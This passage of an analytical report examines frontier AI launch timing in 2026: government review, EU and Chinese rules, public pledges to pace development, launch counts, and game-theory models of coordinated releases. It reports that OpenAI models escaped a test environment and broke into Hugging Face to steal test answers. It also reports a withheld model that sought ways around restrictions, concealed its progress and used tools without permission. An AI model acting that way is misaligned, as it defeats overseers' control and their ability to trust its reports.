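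O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5 a few hours after OpenAI announced its preview. Neither event counts as a release, but the review may have brought them close together. Lutnick had spoken to Altman on the Wednesday, and his letter to Anthropic was dated that Friday, so the simplest explanation is that the same officials dealt with both companies in the same week.

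### Did the review put GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1 on the same day?

Meta also released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, but the review probably did not affect its date. Reuters, citing the New York Times, reported on 23 June that Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement to share its models with the government. The administration was pressing it to sign one. Meta could have quietly signed in the 16 days before the release, but officials would then have had to test the model very quickly.

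Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) describes the company's own safety tests and mentions no government review. The model was well behind the frontier on Epoch's scores, so it may not have been powerful enough to interest the reviewers. If Meta did launch without a review, a company could decline one in July 2026 and still release a model.

Meta could have chosen its launch day in response to OpenAI. *白宫加速制定AI模型发布标准，前沿模型发布受限将成常态？* (赵) relayed a Financial Times report that GPT-5.6 would be released more widely the following week. OpenAI then announced the exact day late on Tuesday 7 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). Meta could hardly have prepared its whole launch in the two days after that, since it also opened a new programming interface for developers and published endorsements from partners who had already tried the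 model. But it could have moved the launch by a day or so.

Coincidence is also quite likely. In the launch record up to 13 August, the seven developers other than OpenAI had 52 release days between them over 293 weekdays. An OpenAI launch therefore had roughly a one in six chance of falling on the same day as one of their releases.

xAI looks more like a company reacting to a rival. Elon Musk announced that Grok 4.5 was coming soon during the night after OpenAI gave its date, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026), and xAI released it on 8 July, a day before GPT-5.6. A government review can therefore attract other launches indirectly. Once officials allow a company to announce its date, competitors can arrange theirs around it.

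### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, document their work and report serious incidents. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the law's threshold for such risks. The law presumes that a model has reached this threshold once its training has used 10²⁵ operations. That usually happens long before launch, and the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

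Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice must also send the EU's AI Office a safety report by about the time of launch. Under the code, outside evaluators should have 20 business days to test a model. This is the closest thing to a waiting period, but a developer can prepare its launch during the same weeks. The Commission can restrict or recall a model, but neither the law nor the code sets a release date.

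China comes closer to licensing. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a company whose service could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, a new chatbot needs the regulator's approval before it opens to the public in mainland China. The measures set no date or minimum wait, so the launch depends on when the regulator finishes. They don't apply to services offered only abroad.

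This system has already led rival developers to launch on the same day. On 31 August 2023, Baidu, SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu AI all opened chatbots to the Chinese public after the regulator approved them. Baidu had been testing its chatbot with a limited group since March. None of these was a frontier model.

### One clearance day for two models

A review that takes the same time for every developer doesn't bring launches closer together. Suppose Alder, one of the two invented developers, submits a finished model on 1 February and Birch submits one on 22 February. If officials take 30 days to review each model, they clear Alder's on 3 March and Birch's on 24 March, so the launches are still three weeks apart.

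Now suppose that the officials who must approve the models meet only once a month, and that their March meeting falls on Wednesday the 3rd. They clear both models that day, Alder's after 30 days and Birch's after nine, and both companies launch at ten the next morning. Neither company has seen the other's plans, and the officials never aimed for a joint launch, unlike the officials in proposals for a supervised schedule.

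An observer with only the launch dates would see two rivals, Alder and Birch, release flagship models at the same hour. A safety report might also show that Alder's model had reached outside testers in January, suggesting that Alder had held a finished model for a month and released it only when Birch was ready. The two companies would appear to have promised to wait for each other. Comparing them with Chinese developers, who kept launching in February, would seem to support that explanation, but an American government review would produce the same difference because it slows only American companies.

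The submission and clearance dates would correct the mistake by showing that Alder had asked to launch in February and that both companies had acted within a day of the decision. But the government doesn't have to publish either date, and it hasn't even published the framework.

Actual release dates show a similar pattern. Between late January and mid-August 2026, the longest gap between launches by the eight leading developers ran from 12 June, the day of the export directive, to 30 June, the day officials lifted the controls. Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Meta then all released models within ten days. Someone unaware of the government's actions could easily think the developers had agreed to delay releases and that the agreement had just collapsed.

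The government may have caused part of the 18-day gap, both by delaying GPT-5.6 and by making other companies nervous. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, warned at the time that arbitrary use of export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models". But the three Chinese developers didn't launch anything during the gap either, and American officials had no say over their dates. If launches had been random at the same average rate, there would have been at least one gap that long about three times in four.

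## Have AI developers openly agreed to slow down together?

On 12 September 2026, leaders of four of the largest AI developers publicly backed slower development. They didn't say how much slower, and their companies launched about as many models in the next nine and a half weeks as in the previous nine and a half. OpenAI held back one flagship that autumn because the model missed its safety thresholds, but there is no sign that it did so by agreement with a rival.

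### From the option of a pause to a plan

Anthropic was the first leading developer to call for a way to pause together, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, head of the company's research institute, wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development.

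They also wrote that if developers had a reliable way to check on one another, Anthropic expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes the passage.

OpenAI had published a different position a day earlier. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national safety framework and a stronger role for CAISI, the government's testing centre. In a passage quoted by MLex (2026), OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". But in another plan from June, OpenAI wanted an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown "when needed", so the two developers differed mainly on whether companies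 or governments should take the lead.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*. It launched with 1,134 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

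The AI lab employees who signed the open letter didn't ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also read it as a request to prepare for future coordination. The letter wasn't purely an employee initiative, since Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

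On September 4, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter urging frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed the same day that its AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. Altman also told staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and seek to coordinate with other developers, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*.

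Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, adding that progress would still seem fast. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable version of the swarm of agents behind the Hugging Face break-in could take over the entire internet.

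Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At about 11 a.m., Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, posted "Dario is right". Musk had stayed out of the industry's earlier appeals. At 12:30 p.m., Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said that "the details need working through".

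### Promises, conditions and opinions

Most of these statements didn't commit their authors to anything. The table separates what each one promised from what the promise depended on.

| Date (2026) | Who | Commitment | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | OpenAI | None on pace; governments should set the rules | – |
| 4 June | Anthropic | An expectation that it would slow down or pause | Others near the frontier do the same, and there is a way to verify it |
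| 28 July | Employees of several developers | None; a request to the US government | – |
| 12 September | Amodei, for Anthropic | Outside evaluators inside the company | None |
| 12 September | Amodei, for Anthropic | Shared safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Other companies take part, with government support for some forms of coordination |
| 12 September | Altman, for OpenAI | The same kind of outside evaluators | None |
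| 12 September | Musk and Hassabis | None; agreement with the essay | – |
| 13 September | Altman, for OpenAI | Written safety cases before major training runs | None |

The unconditional promises cover inspection and safety work, but not the pace of development. Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished products. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Altman called this a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

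A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to go ahead. Altman said that OpenAI now writes one before any training run that it expects to "significantly increase capability". *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports his explanation that older company frameworks mainly covered the release of finished models and neglected what happens during development. A safety case could delay a training run if the evidence is weak, but a company that writes its own can also decide when the evidence is good enough.

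The June statement comes closest to a promise to slow down, but it is weak. Anthropic wrote "we expect that we would", not "we will", and the verification systems it required didn't exist. The company also wanted a pause to include well-resourced developers in several countries, and thought someone would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out these conditions. Anthropic would therefore have been free to continue if any one developer near the frontier had done so.

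By September, Amodei was ready to start with fewer participants. His second step involves only companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments is a separate third step, though the steps don't have to happen strictly in order. He also limited how far the second step could go, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China.

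That ceiling is probably low. If American developers are six months ahead and Chinese developers keep to their present speed, the Americans could delay reaching any given level of capability by at most six months without falling behind, whether they paused once or slowed down gradually.

Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, which would require a lead of at least that long. Public releases suggest the lead is much shorter. In July, Kimi K3 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, seven weeks after Anthropic released that model. The real lead is longer than seven weeks, because Claude Fable 5 was ahead of both and American companies have stronger models in-house, but it would have to be several times seven weeks to provide the time Amodei wanted. The second step would therefore achieve only part of its purpose without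 the third.

Outsiders also have no baseline for judging whether a developer has slowed down, because only the company would know what it would have done without the pledge. Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, and that companies should take "adequate time" to align their models (make them behave as intended) and put safeguards in place. A developer could spend a month longer on each model than it otherwise would have and still improve its models faster than it did in 2025.

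None of these commitments mentions launch dates. The full pause discussed in June would affect launch dates, since Felstead describes it as an agreement to stop both developing and releasing products. The September proposals might delay a launch if an evaluator found a problem, but such a delay would affect one company at a time. Even a shared limit on the rate of progress would leave each developer free to choose its launch day.

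### What the confirmed talks covered

Amodei thought some forms of coordination on pace would be legally difficult, and he asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust (competition) law. Altman wrote in reply late on Sunday 13 September that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of ...", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).

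Altman said OpenAI could begin the work of giving people confidence in its safety, and the specific change he described was the use of safety cases. Some headlines turned this into a promise to slow AI down without waiting for Congress. He did support pacing elsewhere in his posts, and said it didn't mean stopping.

Two days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told reporters in Washington that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), which reprints Bloomberg's report, gives the fullest account. Lehane described the subject only as safety and compared the work to airlines helping each other avoid accidents. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's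 questions, so the account comes only from OpenAI.

Lehane did not list the topics. Shared industry standards for monitoring models and dealing with misalignment are likely ones, because Altman favoured them in his posts. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff suggests others, since it would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to steal data. The bill reflects which exchanges legislators thought might need protection, and the three companies may not have discussed the same topics.

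The companies could also have discussed the pace of AI development in their talks. Altman wrote on 12 September that the need to pace the frontier had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, roughly when the talks took place. It would be surprising if people from the three companies had met to discuss dangerous AI without mentioning how fast it was improving. But Lehane's confidence about antitrust law suggests otherwise, because exchanging safety methods is much easier to defend legally than agreeing to limit progress.

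If the companies discussed pace, they probably didn't reach an agreement on it. On 5 October, Altman argued that the benefits of AI justified accepting some risks. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) described this as pushing back against Anthropic's call for slower development. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to AI capability, which it would have had little reason to do if they had already agreed on pace. The public disagreement probably wasn't hiding a private agreement, because these companies had said openly that they wanted to coordinate and would have had little to gain from pretending that they had failed.

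The talks began "several weeks" before 15 September, or around the second half of August, so the three companies were probably already in contact when Anthropic and Google released models and OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra in the first week of September. This overlap does not show that they coordinated the launches. Meta, which Lehane did not name as a participant, launched a model the same week, and companies that had just agreed to slow down would be unlikely to begin with one of the most crowded weeks of the year.

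### Releases before and after 12 September

The launch record is a rough test of whether the four companies slowed down. The two periods below each last 67 days. The second ends on 17 November, when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

| Developer | 7 July to 11 September | 12 September to 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5; Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5; Sonnet 5.5; Haiku 5.5; Fable 5.2 |
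| OpenAI | GPT-5.6; GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol and Luna; GPT-6.1 Sol; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash; Gemini 3.7 Flash; one model in early September | Gemini 4 Carbon; Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| xAI | Grok 4.5; Grok 4.6 | None recorded |
| Total | 9 | 9 |

The total didn't change, although the second period's count may be slightly low because the autumn records are less complete. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that made specific promises, had four launches between them in the first period and seven in the second. That rise could easily be chance. If 11 launches fell at random across two equal periods, the second would have at least seven about 27% of the time.

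These figures are less consistent with a large drop in launches. If Anthropic and OpenAI had halved their launch rate after 12 September, the chance of seven or more of their 11 launches falling in the second period would be about 4%. If all four companies had halved their rate, the chance of at least nine of their 18 launches falling in that period would be about 11%. A cut of a quarter would be impossible to detect in so short a time.

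But the number of launches is a poor measure of how fast companies are developing models, particularly in the first few weeks. Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models of 22 September, which came out within hours of each other, must have been almost finished when Amodei published his essay. It was too late to slow their development, though the companies could have delayed their release. By mid-November, a slower pace could have shown up in the final training and testing of new models, but a September decision to postpone the next large training run might not affect releases until 2027.

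Nolan also discounted the September launches because the models weren't a major step up in capability and so weren't frontier models. This was the journalist's judgement, not a reply from the companies. Anthropic's comment was about safety. It acknowledged that Opus 5.5 was its first release since the essay, and said that the model had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing to date and that outside groups had also evaluated it. Opus 5.5 had safeguards that Anthropic had previously reserved for Fable 5.1.

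Cheaper models can spread existing capabilities without making the best models more capable, so a developer could sincerely want to slow the frontier and still cut its prices. This argument is weaker for Opus 5.5, which counts as a frontier model because, by Anthropic's account, it matches Fable 5.1. Its release would also have given Anthropic's rivals a new reason to hurry, since a cheaper model of the same quality draws customers away just as a better one does.

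The argument doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because they were the two highest-ranked models in the world. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 57 days after GPT-5.6, then took somewhat longer, about ten weeks, to release GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5, then took slightly less time, no more than 77 days, to release Fable 5.2. One interval per company isn't enough to show a trend, and OpenAI's longer wait has a specific explanation.

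### The flagship that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, but put the model on hold shortly before its developer conference on 29 September. The Chinese business outlet Huxiu reported in *你放假，AI在进化* (2026) that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had explained the decision to journalists. Jain said Astra had made a large advance on many complex reasoning tasks but had missed the company's thresholds for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them clearly what it had done.

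According to the same report, the model sometimes looked for ways around restrictions during tests in a closed environment. It also concealed its progress and tried to use tools without permission. These problems matter more for a model that works on its own for hours than for one that only answers questions, because users may not notice them until the model has acted. They also resemble what went wrong in the Hugging Face incident.

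This delay is the best evidence that a developer put safety ahead of a launch that autumn. It fits Amodei's description of pacing, in which companies take enough time to align and safeguard a model before releasing it. The delay also left OpenAI without the flagship that the audience at its developer conference was expecting. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship, depending on when in October OpenAI would have launched GPT-6.1.

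The delay isn't evidence of an agreement, however. OpenAI attributed it to the model's test results, and the same thresholds would have led to the same decision without Amodei's essay. If the two companies had agreed to hold back, the delay of OpenAI's flagship should also have coincided with fewer releases from Anthropic, but Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 the day before the conference and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October.

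OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Huxiu reported that some investment bank analysts saw the decision as good business, because a model that leaked data or damaged a customer's systems could bring compensation claims, penalties and a lasting loss of trust. These reasons make OpenAI's restraint weaker evidence of what it would do if a delay were good for safety but bad for business.

The company still released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, around the time of the conference, at a fifth of Astra's price. OpenAI said Sol was somewhat less capable than Astra overall but almost as good at coding and operating a computer. Customers therefore got most of the improvement on some of the most commercially important tasks without using Astra, which had failed its tests. This is good news if Sol behaved better than Astra, but it also shows that delaying a flagship model may do little to slow the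 spread of new capabilities.

### Empty or self-serving?

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic on 12 September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their appeals would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour. Two days later, Vice President JD Vance similarly said that companies begging the government to regulate them felt like a Trojan horse.

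Other critics said a slowdown would help the companies' profits. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, thought an expensive race to build ever-larger models might no longer be the best sales pitch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Yildirim (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the companies' interest in antitrust law added to the suspicion.

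A leader has something to gain from a slowdown that keeps everyone in roughly the same order. Followers also have a motive in Zhang and colleagues' game, where both developers earn more if they release less often. But if slowing down together would be profitable, the companies are more likely to do it, so the charge that their talk of a slowdown is self-serving is hard to reconcile with the charge that it is empty. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI arm, alleging that the companies had actually agreed to slow down. Their complaint relied on public statements and press reports and contained no internal documents, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

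On speed, at least, the launch record better supports those who call the talk empty. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic shortly before Amodei's essay. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement criticising Anthropic alone. The signatories called it "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while trying to build it first.

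The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, The Next Web reported. This is perhaps their strongest point, because Anthropic had promised to stop on its own if its models became too dangerous, and by June it had replaced that promise with an expectation that it would stop if everyone else did. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they can't all have wanted Anthropic to slow down.

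In a second essay the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defended Anthropic's strategy and denied that the company was rushing to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. He argued that a leading company can pull its competitors towards better practices because they want the same recruits and customers. He conceded that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and said that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

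OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic's outside evaluators is a good example of the effect Amodei described. It's less clear that the same effect could get developers to slow down. They can copy a rival's evaluation programme without losing customers, but if they match its slower pace, they give up the chance to overtake it.

Amodei also wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. The tone had changed noticeably since June, when the company wanted the world to be able to pause and expected to join in under the right conditions. Instead of a pause, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He said Anthropic had already taken its first voluntary steps towards such a framework.

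One promise from September had visibly taken effect by then, as Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. They can see, for example, when the company starts a training run and how long it spends on safety before the next one. If they publish what they find, outsiders will be able to judge whether Anthropic has slowed down without inferring it from release dates.

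## Would coordinated release timing benefit the public?

The public would probably gain most if rival AI developers agreed on the tests a model must pass before launch. A shared launch day would bring few benefits, and taking turns to launch might be worse than no agreement. These judgements rest partly on mathematical models with guessed inputs, which in one case came from a language model.

### Three agreements and the dates they produce

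Suppose a developer called Alder finishes a model on 1 March, and its rival, Birch, finishes one on 1 May. Their launch dates depend on what they have agreed.

| Agreement | Alder launches | Birch launches |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on the same day | 1 June | 1 June |
| Take turns, three months apart | 1 April | 1 July |
| Give outside testers the finished model for a month first | 1 April | 1 June |

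Under the same-day agreement, Alder waits three months to release its model, mostly because Birch is slower. If the companies take turns, Birch waits two months for its slot. Only the testing agreement makes each wait depend on work on the model itself, and it lets whichever company is ready first launch first.

### Why both companies skip a month of testing

In this example with invented figures, Alder and Birch finish comparable models on the same day, and each could spend a month testing before it launches. If both test, each earns $100 million. A company that skips testing launches a month earlier and takes $20 million of sales from a rival that tests. Each untested model also has a 10% chance of causing an accident that turns customers and regulators against both companies. An accident would cost each company $80 million, so each untested model lowers each company's expected profit by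 $8 million. The table gives expected profits in millions of dollars, with Alder's first.

| | Birch tests | Birch skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests** | 100, 100 | 72, 112 |
| **Alder skips testing** | 112, 72 | 84, 84 |

Alder earns $12 million more by skipping testing, whatever Birch does, and the same is true of Birch. So both skip it and earn $84 million, when both would have earned $100 million by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the term for the developers' position in the summer of 2026. The public does even worse, because an accident also harms everyone else, and the table leaves out that harm.

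A binding common launch date, one month after both companies finish, changes the result because skipping the tests no longer gives a company a head start. The $20 million therefore no longer affects its decision.

| With a common date | Birch tests | Birch skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests** | 100, 100 | 92, 92 |
| **Alder skips testing** | 92, 92 | 84, 84 |

Each company now earns $8 million more by testing, whatever its rival does. A promise alone wouldn't be enough, because a company that launched early without testing would make $112 million instead of $100 million. A penalty of more than $12 million would remove that incentive.

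However, the common date gives both companies a spare month without requiring them to use it for testing. If testing cost more than $8 million, neither would test. If Alder could instead use the month for more post-training and win $15 million of Birch's sales with a better model, it would earn $107 million, and the dilemma would return. A shared condition avoids this by requiring the tests. The testers would need the finished model for the whole month, and any change to it would restart the month. Safety fixes would need an exception, or a company would have a reason to leave a flaw unfixed.

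Taking turns also removes the head start, but it makes missing a turn very expensive. With two companies and three months between launches, each gets a slot every six months. If Alder finds a safety problem shortly before its slot, it has to launch anyway or wait another six months. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model loses half its share of revenue in about 12 weeks, so Alder would be under great pressure to launch.

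If companies took turns releasing models, one would usually be behind, and there is also some evidence that people take more risks when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind, in which a safe move advances a company by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. The unsafe move earns more in every round, but a company that has taken many risks is more likely to lose all its earnings at the end. Executives may behave differently from people in an experiment, but they face a similar delay between the reward and the risk.

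### When restraint needs no enforcement

A single-round payoff table can make cooperation look harder than it is, because real developers interact repeatedly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* analyses a game in which two companies continually choose how fast to develop their models. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the companies' top speed. Once the better model gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

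The result depends on the "effective hazard", a single constant level of disaster risk that would make racing exactly as profitable as it is under the game's changing risk. There are three cases:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain permanent restraint.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable, and a company facing a rival that always races would do better to slow down for a while.

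With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, for example, both companies would earn more by keeping pace with safety research, but a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing would earn about 1.5% less than if it raced too. A promise would be worthless at lower hazards, but in this middle range the threat of a renewed race can enforce an agreement, so the agreement mainly has to reassure each company that the other will hold back.

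The companies in the game care only about their own profits, so a danger that falls mostly on other people wouldn't restrain them. A binding rule matters most for dangers of this kind.

The game models the speed of development, but it also implies a risk in delaying releases. If rivals can't see a company's internal models until launch, restraint is sustainable in the middle range only if the time between building a model and launching it is short enough. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival finds out. An agreement to hold back finished models for months could therefore encourage a hidden race, unless the companies disclosed what they had built.

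Safety conditions could also encourage developers to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that divide their computing power between customers, safety and research on more capable models. They compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them would ruin them all. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race. If safety research became a quarter more productive and the developers kept the same speed, the chance would fall to 63%. But they speed up because racing is less dangerous, so the chance falls only to 66%.

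The condition still helps, but less than its designers might expect. Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies committed to internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord sets no limit on speed and no penalties. In the model, the accord could reduce risk without slowing the race.

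### A head start for people who repair software

Waiting can also protect the public by giving defenders time to find and fix security flaws before attackers have the same tools. *The Oracle's Gambit* compares three choices for a developer whose new model is good at finding such flaws: release it to everyone at once, give it to defenders first, or withhold it from both sides.

The defender and the attacker then work on the same flaws for 48 one-week rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or can work backwards from a shipped patch. Each step has some chance of success each week, and a better model raises that chance.

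Nobody measured these chances. The researchers gave test results and other evidence to GPT-5.1, which played five security experts and estimated the figures. For Claude Mythos Preview, for example, it put the weekly chance of finding a flaw at 31% and of writing an exploit at 26%. For a single flaw, ignoring the route through a shipped patch, the estimates imply these average times:

| Who has which model | Attacker is ready after | Defender ships a patch after |
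|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

In these estimates, better models help attackers more than defenders, mainly because the weekly chance of writing an exploit rises from 4% with GPT-4o to 26% with Mythos Preview. The attacker is ready three weeks before the patch if both sides get Mythos Preview at once, but the patch comes first if only the defender gets it.

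The study also scores how well defenders do overall, counting the damage from attacks and the cost of the defenders' work, with scores closer to zero being better. When both sides have the same model, the score barely changes from GPT-4o (−13.79) to Mythos Preview (−13.22), and attacks become about a quarter more frequent. When the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the score improves to −9.47. The benefit therefore depends on the defender having a better model than the attacker, and withholding the model from both doesn't create that advantage.

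With two flaws, the developer's best plan was to give defenders access 24 weeks before the public. This scored 3.48 higher than an immediate public release, with a penalty of 1.2 for the delay. With one flaw, the best head start was 12 weeks. Releasing to defenders first was the best option in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied GPT-5.1's estimates.

Those percentages make the result look firmer than it is. One language model played all five expert roles, so their judgments aren't independent and could all be wrong in the same direction. The researchers also had no public data on what a delay costs a developer, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which the developer faces a real trade-off. The general preference for a head start is more credible than the figure of 24 weeks.

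Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, is an example of the benefit. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reportedly used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before its public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public nine weeks after announcing the preview.

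But *The Oracle's Gambit* assumes there is only one developer. In the real market, the head start ends when any company releases a comparable model to everyone. A developer that waited 24 weeks alone would also lose about four fifths of the market share its model could have had, if an unreleased model loses its appeal as quickly as one on sale. If every developer with a comparable model waited, none would lose customers to the others by waiting. This is probably the best argument for coordinating release timing.

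The case for giving defenders a head start supports a shared condition, such as a minimum period of access for them before any public launch. A common launch day wouldn't help defenders unless they got the models earlier. If developers took turns, the first public launch would give attackers the new capability while the other companies were still waiting to release their models. The shared condition should lapse once a comparable model is public, because further waiting would then achieve little.

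### Who would have to wait?

Attackers don't always need a developer's permission, because they can steal a model's weights, train another model on its answers, or download a rival's model. Commey therefore compares how quickly different groups find a substitute for a withheld model.

In the baseline case, well-equipped attackers take an average of 1.05 years to get a substitute for the model, and ordinary defenders take 1.43. After a year, about 61% of these attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders. Publishing the model immediately would help a larger share of defenders than of well-equipped attackers, because more of the defenders would otherwise still be waiting. But it would also help amateur attackers, most of whom have no other way to get a powerful model.

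Commey assumed these times for illustration, and they are not measurements or expert estimates. The general result doesn't depend on the exact figures. Under the model's assumptions, withholding gives well-equipped attackers more time with the capability than defenders get if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster.

The model also gives the chance that a group of defenders with early access puts protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public launch:

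μ / (μ + λ) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)].

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. In the baseline case, μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95. A 30-day head start succeeds 18% of the time, and a 24-week head start succeeds 58% of the time. Even an unlimited head start succeeds only 72% of the time, because some attackers find a substitute first.

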